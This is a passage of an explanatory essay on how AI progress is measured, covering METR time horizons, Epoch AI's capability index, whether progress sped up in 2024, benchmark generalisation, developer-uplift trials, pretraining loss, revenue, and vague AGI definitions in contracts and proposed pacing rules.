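The strict score depends on how the errors are spread across questions, so it can't be worked out from the single-try score alone. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97.8 per cent of the time would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has that single-try score, but its strict score was 92.4 per cent, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

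These scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had failed. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people got 91 per cent of a sample of the final questions right, but nobody tested whether they could do so 16 times in a row.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models could reason before answering. Under the strict rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35 per cent at low effort and 68 per cent at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Gemini 4 Neon 92 to 86 at the highest effort but lost 74 to 87 at low effort. A forecast that doesn't specify the reasoning effort can therefore be right at one level and wrong at another.

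An evaluator can test whether a small budget caused a poor result by raising the budget and checking whether the score rises. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on maths and symbol tasks from 55 to 98 per cent, but its score on vision tasks rose only from 67 to 70. So a small budget could explain a poor result in maths, but not one in vision.

### Errors in the analysis

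Until March 2026, METR fitted its curves with a penalty on steep slopes, a common technique called *regularization*. The penalty was too strong and made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so growth looked faster than it was. When METR corrected the mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent fall is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at the recent pace.

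Other choices in the analysis matter more. In one experiment, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, so it crossed 50 per cent at a longer task length. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent.

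The human times are another source of error. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, because the highest values in any set of noisy measurements include some overestimates. METR estimates, very roughly, that correcting for this would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent. If METR also left out the public tasks, the horizon would be between five and six hours.

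These corrections could rescue much of the old claim that horizons double every seven months, which gave an upper estimate of 4.8 hours for February 2026. But if faulty measurement explained the miss, better tests should have brought later results back towards the old trend. By November 2026 the trend implied about eight hours, while METR's update with much longer tasks put the best models at about 40 hours. It is therefore better to reject the claim than to blame the tests.

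The choice of baseline can also create a miss. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but about on trend on Epoch AI's. Todd suspected that the two indexes contain different tests. But the figure for Epoch AI's index was an outside estimate converted from Anthropic's own scores, so different tests can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the record, so a model that caught up would be far above Anthropic's trend but level with everyone else's.

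Todd also said in advance what would point to a real speed-up, including the next one or two big releases being above the ECI trend. In Epoch AI's fit from September 2026, the record-setting models of April and June were only 1.6 and 0.5 points above the line, well within its margin of error. Including those two models in the fit pulled the line towards them, but they still give little sign of a further acceleration.

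### The apparent speed-up of 2024

It is harder to decide whether AI progress sped up in 2024, because the models and the tests changed at about the same time.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit bends in April 2024, when the rate rises from about 8 points a year to 15.5. The later rate could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the bend could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024.

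In April 2026 Epoch AI published a stricter test using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure it fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the results up to a given date, then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. It repeated the process after adding one more result to the fitted data each time. Curves that only fit noise tend to do badly on this test because they predict later results poorly.

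Three of the four measures (the ECI, time horizons and the maths index) showed an acceleration. On these, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

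A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. This explanation is acceptable by Lakatos's rule because someone could test it by giving old and new models more attempts and tools and seeing whether the speed-up appears. Epoch AI also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a bend.

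The dates fit less neatly, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, after the entire range Epoch AI's earlier analysis gave for the bend. But that analysis forced its two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September could look like a bend some months earlier.

### Lewis's rival explanation

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a change in the tests may have produced the speed-up. From 2024, researchers published many new benchmarks, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. As the ECI came to rely on these benchmarks, it may have become less a measure of general ability and more a measure of reasoning.

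AI companies' revenue shows how a total can speed up when its parts don't. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, largely because Anthropic made up more of the total. An index of AI capability could accelerate in the same way if reasoning had always improved faster than other abilities and gradually came to count for more in it.

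Lewis's main evidence is about what the slope measures in the ECI's equation, which psychologists call *discrimination*. He found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The equation corrects for this only if the benchmarks all measure the same ability and their curves have the same shape, which he doubts.

METR's tasks may have a similar problem. They include 66 very short tasks from one collection and 157 mostly longer ones from another. Models' total scores began to climb faster at about 25 per cent, roughly where the short tasks end. Lewis thinks the longer tasks separate models more sharply because each is a chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step chain 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will complete the chain 36 per cent of the time. Steady improvement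 would therefore appear to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon bend for the same reason, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. His explanation also fits WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no bend. In the maths index, the one benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40 per cent lower than the others. The index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's, although Lewis admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

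He calls his evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if the models really had sped up, the tests had become sharper, and the equation had corrected for the tests properly. The difference in slopes could also be an artefact, because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling on older benchmarks, which can make the slopes for those benchmarks too low. He chose the 2024 cut-off for convenience, looked up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself, and didn't recalculate the ECI with only the older or only the newer benchmarks.

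Sharper tests alone don't explain why reasoning models pulled away from the rest. They should have widened the gaps between all the models tested, but Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year up to February 2025, compared with 14 for reasoning models since September 2024. The two periods overlap by only about five months, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that Lewis needs the stronger version of his argument, in which the new tests favoured reasoning in particular. With that version, Lewis can accept that AI became much better at reasoning and dispute only whether the ECI should count this as faster progress in general.

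Another distortion in the time horizon could exaggerate the speed-up. The best horizon rose from about 6 minutes to 39 minutes during 2024, mostly within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models. But if this were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once models passed half an hour, and it didn't.

### What would separate the two explanations

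Continued fast growth in the ECI won't settle the dispute. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI published a forecast that the next record would be between about 162 and 171 if it came early that month. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, almost exactly on the trend line. This supports the forecast, but Lewis would also expect the ECI to keep rising quickly as long as it relies on the newer tests.

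Other observations would distinguish the explanations better, because each predicts a different result.

| Observation | If the models sped up | If the tests caused the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models take the same broad set of tasks, none of them near its ceiling | Progress bends upwards in 2024 | Progress is steady |
| Epoch AI recalculates the ECI with the same mix of subjects and similar slopes before and after 2024 | The bend remains | The bend shrinks or disappears |
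| METR refits its trend without the very short tasks | The bend remains | One steeper line fits the whole period |
| Models get more attempts and outside tools on WeirdML | A bend appears | Progress stays steady |

Recalculating the ECI with fewer benchmarks makes the index noisier, and noise can hide a real change in the trend. Before trusting the result, Epoch AI would have to simulate models whose progress speeds up in 2024 and confirm that the smaller set of benchmarks could detect the speedup.

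METR's check would take the least work, since METR gives each model its whole set of tasks and wouldn't need to run anything new. According to Lewis, METR found steeper growth on the longer tasks alone in its original study, as his explanation predicts. But models from before 2024 failed most of those tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how fast AI was improving then. METR would get a clearer answer by adding more tasks of one to 15 minutes, which the older models could sometimes do.

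## What a rising curve shows about general intelligence

Even if AI models did start improving faster in 2024 and the tests measured this correctly, that would only be a finding about the tested tasks. The measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. People who say that AI is becoming more intelligent usually mean that it is getting better at those tasks too.

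### Green emeralds and grue ones

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that observations alone never determine what to expect next. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. If the date is 1 January 2030, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. The observations therefore fit the belief that all emeralds are green and the belief that they are all grue equally well, but the first belief implies that an emerald first examined in 2030 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

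Goodman argued that nobody believes emeralds are grue because people have long used "green" successfully in predictions, but not "grue". In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) applies the problem to AI benchmarks, where the rival descriptions are much easier to believe. A model that does well on a law test may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a text that comes with the question, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions predict different results only when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law and write a memo about it. A thousand more questions of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between the descriptions, because they all predict success on those too.

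Rising scores in law, mathematics and coding fit both "AI is becoming more intelligent" and "AI is getting better at short, self-contained tasks with answers that a program can check". Goodman's appeal to past success doesn't help much in choosing between them, because psychologists have a long record of predicting things about people from their intelligence, but nobody has a comparable record with machines. Choosing requires testing AI on work that is long, messy or hard to score, where the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

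### Checking that each step starts where the last one ended

Arguments about AI usually take several steps to get from a score to a conclusion. A model does well on a benchmark, so people say that it reasons well. They then expect a product built on it to do professional work, so a firm plans to save money with it. Reynolds proposes a *projectibility audit*, which checks these steps one at a time. The evaluator records the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period at the start and end of each step. If any of these differ between the end of one step and the start of the next, somebody has to show that the difference doesn't matter.

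For a legal research assistant, the steps look like this.

| Step | Starts from | Ends at | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | Questions the model has answered | New questions written under the same rules | Results on kinds of question the developers held back |
| Capability | The score | "The model reasons well about law" | Predicted links with other tests, and evidence of how the model reaches its answers |
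| Product | The model alone | Drafts from a product with a legal database | The product's results on a firm's own requests |
| Review | Drafts | Memos that lawyers have checked | Errors in the same memos before and after the check |
| Consequence | Errors and costs | A decision to use the product | A comparison with the firm's other options |

The argument is most likely to fail after the capability step. "The model reasons well about law" doesn't specify any cases, conditions or outcome, so it is too vague to support the product step. Someone would have to replace it with a claim such as "models with higher scores make fewer errors in this firm's memos", and test that. Such claims can be badly wrong. Reynolds cites work by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. For sexism and racism, the models' ranking by questionnaire answers was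 the reverse of their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks.

Two sound studies can also leave a serious defect unmeasured. Suppose that in one, a model answers 90 per cent of a benchmark's legal questions correctly, and in the other, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in a product's drafts. These results don't show that the final memos are reliable, because the product might overlook a crucial case in a fifth of them, and lawyers who check only the citations that are there would not notice.

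Companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools searched trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, each company's tools gave false or unsupported answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

Combining two studies can mislead even when they cover the same systems and requests. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and the other finds that lawyers catch 90 per cent of defects on average. If high-scoring systems mostly omit cases, low-scoring ones mostly invent them, and omissions are harder to catch, then the average overstates how much checking helps with the high-scoring systems.

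### Reynolds's law firm

Reynolds works through an imaginary example with invented results. An employment-law practice in Ontario wants a product to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The product's model scores high on a legal reasoning benchmark.

The firm tries the product on 200 past requests of each kind. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities each memo has to cite. A memo is defective if a citation leads nowhere, if a cited passage doesn't support the point, or if an authority on the list is missing. The firm decides in advance to accept the product only if, after review, fewer than 3 per cent of memos are defective and no citations lead nowhere. It also repeats the test with irrelevant cases near the top of the search results.

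| Request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause | With irrelevant cases | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice | Normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice | With irrelevant cases | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

Two defective memos out of 200 is 1 per cent, but with so few memos the upper limit for the true rate is 3.11 per cent, just above what the firm will accept. More tests could settle whether the true rate is acceptable. The notice memos clearly fail, and success with termination clauses can't make up for that, even though both kinds of request are "employment law".

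The benchmark score played no part in any of these verdicts. The firm tested one product, whose model has the same score for every request, so the score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. To find out whether scores predict defects, the firm would have to run several products with different scores on the same requests. Its local test replaces the argument from the benchmark and doesn't confirm it.

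That suits a firm deciding whether to buy one product, but someone who wants to know whether AI is becoming more capable in general can't test every use. A missing link leaves a claim unsupported but doesn't make it false. Reynolds accepts that reasonably independent kinds of evidence can strengthen a broad claim when they agree. Correlations between benchmarks are evidence of this sort, as is success outside the conditions that benchmarks share.

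### Tasks that call for judgment

In November 2026, METR published results on its longer timed tasks, on which models were still improving exponentially, and on tasks that no program can score. In one of the latter, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful and that the models rated arguments less well than people did.

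METR's tests of individual models show a similar split. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it completed some that no public model had managed before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

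These results show that models are worse at judgment, but their judgment could still be improving quickly. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". These ratings are ordinal and very coarse, so they can show improvement but not its speed. It is also unclear how models can be borderline above the bar when none of their designs was useful, so anyone forecasting progress on this task would have to say which standard they are using.

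Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people often confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and gives several examples:

- **Conceptual arguments.** In a benchmark called LMCA, experts and models rate more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR (2026) used this benchmark in September to test Claude Mythos 5.1.
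- **Research taste.** Another benchmark asks models to design experiments, and rewards designs that need less computing power to reach the same result. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026.
- **Legal work.** On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent in November.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI improves only at maths and coding. But to graph research taste, somebody had to find a version of it that a computer could score. Rating arguments the way an expert would is easier than thinking of good ones. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Only abilities that somebody has found a way to score have curves, so the curves could all be rising quickly while other abilities lag. Matt Putz of METR expects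 trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Checkability may not be what separates the tasks AI does well from those it does badly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working on the company's own research, succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Code is usually easier to check than most other work. "AI is good at whatever a program can check" is therefore another description that fits the benchmarks better than it fits work outside them.

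### Whether AI makes developers faster

If higher scores meant more useful models, people should get more done with those models. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes that AI slowed them down by 19 per cent. The developers had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

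The best models could already complete about half of METR's one-hour tasks by then. The two results are compatible because the trial differed from the time-horizon tests in almost every respect that Reynolds's audit records. It tested people working with AI rather than AI alone, on projects they knew rather than self-contained tasks, and the work had to satisfy the developer rather than pass an automatic check. METR later found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, the coding benchmark.

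In a follow-up, developers with newer models did appear to work faster. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable now, because some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk doing it without AI. The report also cites the fact that many developers now run several AI agents at once.

Both problems can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and make no difference to the rest, saving 25 per cent of the total time. If the developer keeps four of the five faster tasks out of the trial, AI saves only half an hour of the remaining six hours, or about 8 per cent. Timing each task separately also misses the gain from running agents in parallel. A developer who finishes two one-hour tasks in the same hour has doubled their output, but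 each task is still recorded as taking an hour. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the speed-up in its raw data, but can't say how much larger.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a different design. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, no one could keep the easiest work out of the trial. METR counted only the hours people actively worked, however many agents they ran.

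The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than with no AI. It also used a single task with a result measured in seconds, and models were already known to improve quickly on that sort of task. METR could test much better whether the gains are general by repeating the experiment with a task that calls for judgment.

Companies also publish their own figures, which are larger. In a note on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR cites an estimate of around fourfold from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's report that the model increased the lines of code its staff merged eightfold. METR recommends caution with both. In the 2025 trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI helped them, and merging more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress.

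### Pretraining loss

There is one measure of AI that has exact units. Before developers teach a model to answer questions or use tools, they train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large amount of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came first, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *n* words. A word adds one bit to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, two bits if a quarter, and three if an eighth. *Perplexity* expresses the average as a number of equally likely words to choose between, so a loss of three bits is a perplexity of eight.

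One additional bit of loss means the same thing anywhere on the scale, because a program that uses the model to compress the text then needs one more bit of storage per word. The scale has a true zero, where the model predicts every word with certainty. Calculating loss doesn't require assuming an S-shaped curve, so the objection to the ECI's units doesn't apply.

OpenAI published the record of its models' loss on the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual equations relating loss to computing power would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. The acceleration is strong evidence that something about how OpenAI trains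 its models has changed.

Nobody knows how to convert bits into ability, so this doesn't show that the models' abilities are improving seven times faster. Suppose one model gets slightly better at predicting 100 ordinary words on a page, raising the probability it gives each from 50 to 60 per cent. That saves about 26 bits. Another gets much better at predicting the five words that state the key steps of a proof, raising the probability of each from 1 to 50 per cent. That saves about 28 bits. The loss falls by almost the same amount in both cases, but only the second model has learned much mathematics.

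Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares loss to reaction time. Psychologists can measure reaction time in milliseconds, and people with faster reactions tend to do somewhat better on intelligence tests, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. Loss may be a better indicator of intelligence than reaction time, because predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge and some reasoning, while pressing a button quickly doesn't, but neither is measured in units of intelligence.

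Researchers could estimate how loss converts to task results by plotting one against the other for older models, then use that relation to predict newer models' results. This would be worth doing, but the relation might not hold for models trained in a new way. OpenAI's figures also cover only code, and a developer could lower its models' loss on code by training them on more of it, without improving anything else.

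### Judging AI by what people pay for it

Revenue is an appealing measure because it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Customers who keep paying for AI presumably find it useful, whichever abilities it draws on, even for messy work that no benchmark covers. Todd reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. He also estimates that about a fifth of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books bring in about 10 per cent of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023.

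Dollars have a true zero, but like bits they don't convert into ability. If a company halves its prices and customers use its model three times as much, revenue rises by 50 per cent although the model hasn't changed. Competition can also lower revenue even as models improve. Sales also don't show that AI can do a whole job. Law firms were already buying AI in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 couldn't complete a single task on the legal benchmark that Todd cites.

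Revenue also lags behind changes in AI capability. Companies have to try a model, agree a contract and reorganise their work before they spend much on it, so sales can keep growing for years after models stop improving. If one firm in ten uses AI this year and two in ten use it next year, revenue can double without any progress in the models. Testing the claim that "AI has hit a wall" might therefore take years with revenue, when it could take a week with a new set of hard tasks.

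METR's note proposes a way to measure ability in dollars without waiting for customers. An AI agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and then stop making progress. Suppose people need $2,500 to make a program 1 per cent faster, and an agent achieves that for $500 but can't improve it further. The agent is better value on budgets from $500 up to $2,500, where people catch up, so its expenditure horizon is $2,500.

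The $2,500 is METR's rough estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR based the estimate partly on interviews with two regular contributors, who said that a 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work. It then gave several models more than $10,000 each to beat a record from March 2026, and estimated their horizons at between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

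METR can calculate an expenditure horizon as soon as a model is available, and it includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out. But it works only for problems with a numerical goal and a known price for human progress, so it can't cover the open-ended work that makes revenue attractive as a measure.

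## What vague claims about general intelligence cost, and what measuring them costs

Much of what people mean by general intelligence would show up in open-ended work, which nobody can measure well yet. So people use phrases like "AGI" and "far more capable" without a way to measure what they describe. That does little harm in conversation, but OpenAI and Microsoft made an important contract depend on AGI, and the head of Anthropic has proposed a law that would depend on whether one model is significantly more capable than another.

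### A contract that would end at AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI" technologies. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to define when AGI would be achieved. At first the only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which required AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work but did not specify who would judge whether it had.

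A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly switched to defining AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profit its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Accountants can count profit, but the ability to generate it is harder to establish. OpenAI could have argued that a system had the ability years before the money came in, and Microsoft could have insisted on seeing the money. The figure also had nothing to do with intelligence. If the investors' maximum had been $50 billion, the same system would have qualified as AGI at half the profit.

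In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The companies didn't publish a test for the panel to apply.

OpenAI and Microsoft gave up on the idea in April 2026. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone.

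The clause ended before anyone had invoked it, so the harm was mostly uncertainty for the two companies. For almost seven years, Microsoft could have lost technology it had paid for on a date that neither side could predict, and OpenAI could have faced a dispute over any declaration it made. The companies needed a way for the arrangement to end, but it didn't have to involve intelligence, and they eventually replaced AGI with calendar dates and a cap on the payments.

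### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to take over human work, giving each researcher one of two versions of the question. One version asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The first group's combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, and the second group's gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

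An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. The wording made a bigger difference to the forecasts than a remarkable year of progress did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, but the two were still 69 years apart.

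This harms people who plan around one of the numbers. A 25-year-old will expect machines to be able to do all paid work before she retires if she reads only the first number, and after her death if she reads only the second.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel using a narrower wording, asking about AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This wording is better because it specifies whom the AI has to beat and excludes manual work. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good prediction record) said 2047.

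People easily drop that assumption when they repeat the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of such AI this century and names 2050 as the median date if it comes. She is giving it only a 30 per cent chance by 2050. The word "every" matters too, because one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. The year 2047 appears in both surveys but refers to different events, so it doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same.

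### Who moved the goalposts

Two well-known AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because chatbots could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. People who agree with them often say that anyone from 2010 would have called today's models AGI, and that sceptics raise the standard whenever a model meets it. Sceptics say enthusiasts have lowered the standard from a machine that could learn any job to one that can answer questions on any subject.

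It's hard to say who moved the goalposts for general intelligence, because there was never a single definition and both sides can find old texts to support them. In 2007 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, the editors of *Artificial General Intelligence*, admitted that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term". They loosely described systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding that could solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. A current model arguably qualifies, depending on what "reasonable" means. But in a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel adopted Nils Nilsson's goal of a system that can learn to do any of the thousands of jobs people do, and no current model meets that.

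The accusation is fair only against someone who had committed to a standard. ARC Prize did so when it forecast that people would stay more efficient than AI at its games, and it admitted that the forecast had failed. OpenAI had two standards at once, a public one about work and a contractual one about profit.

Vague claims about general intelligence mostly harm people outside the debate. A manager who hears that AGI is here and also that it is decades away learns nothing about what next year's models will do for her company. Asking an enthusiast and a sceptic to predict the results of a test that no model has taken can show whether they really disagree. If they predict the same scores, they disagree only about what "AGI" means.

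### A rule that needs a scale

Anthropic has a direct interest in how a law would treat new models, and its chief executive has proposed such a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers couldn't use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

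Amodei doesn't name a measure in the passage that sets out this rule, or in Anthropic's own, shorter version of it. Under that version, for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and attacks it as hopelessly inadequate. The 14 days are easy to count, but it is much less clear which models the rule covers.

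Suppose an agency had to define "significantly greater" as either five more ECI points or a pretraining loss at least 0.05 bits per word lower. Both measures are reasonable, but they could give opposite answers. The ECI's units are in dispute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

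| Hypothetical new model | Change in ECI | Change in loss | Must it wait, by ECI? | Must it wait, by loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model as before, with much more reinforcement learning | +7 | None | Yes | No |
| New pretrained model, with little reinforcement learning so far | +2 | −0.10 | No | Yes |

If the agency chose loss, the developer could immediately use the first model to work on its successor, although that model is much better at the tasks that matter for research. If the agency chose the ECI, the wait wouldn't apply to the second model, although a few more weeks of training might take it well past the first. Requiring a wait when either measure passes its threshold would cover both models, but also more models that pose no new risk. Since Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is three or four points either way, a threshold of five points would leave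 many cases in doubt.

Developers could also improve their models in small steps. If each new model scored two points more than the one before, none would ever be five points better than its predecessor. annawang (2026) avoids this in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The third model would then be six points ahead and would have to wait. Developers who wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. However, this proposal also uses a phrase, "substantially more capable", as its trigger.

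The choice affects how much delay the rule would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. If developers could decide which improvements were significant, the delay would probably be shorter, leaving less extra time for safety work. If the trigger were too broad, developers and their customers would wait months for trivial updates. No such law exists yet, so both problems can still be avoided.

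### "AI is speeding up AI research", with a number

Most claims about how much AI helps build better AI have come from the companies that make it. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic used a survey of its staff to support a conclusion about risk. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Staff using Claude Mythos Preview later estimated a fourfold gain in productivity, but that estimate had similar problems. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what exactly the question was, how long people spent answering it and what Anthropic itself believes.

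"Four times as productive" contains a number but is hardly clearer than "much more productive". The eightfold rise in merged code is easier to measure, but Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. He still infers that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided each line of code is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

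METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, was a more serious attempt. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

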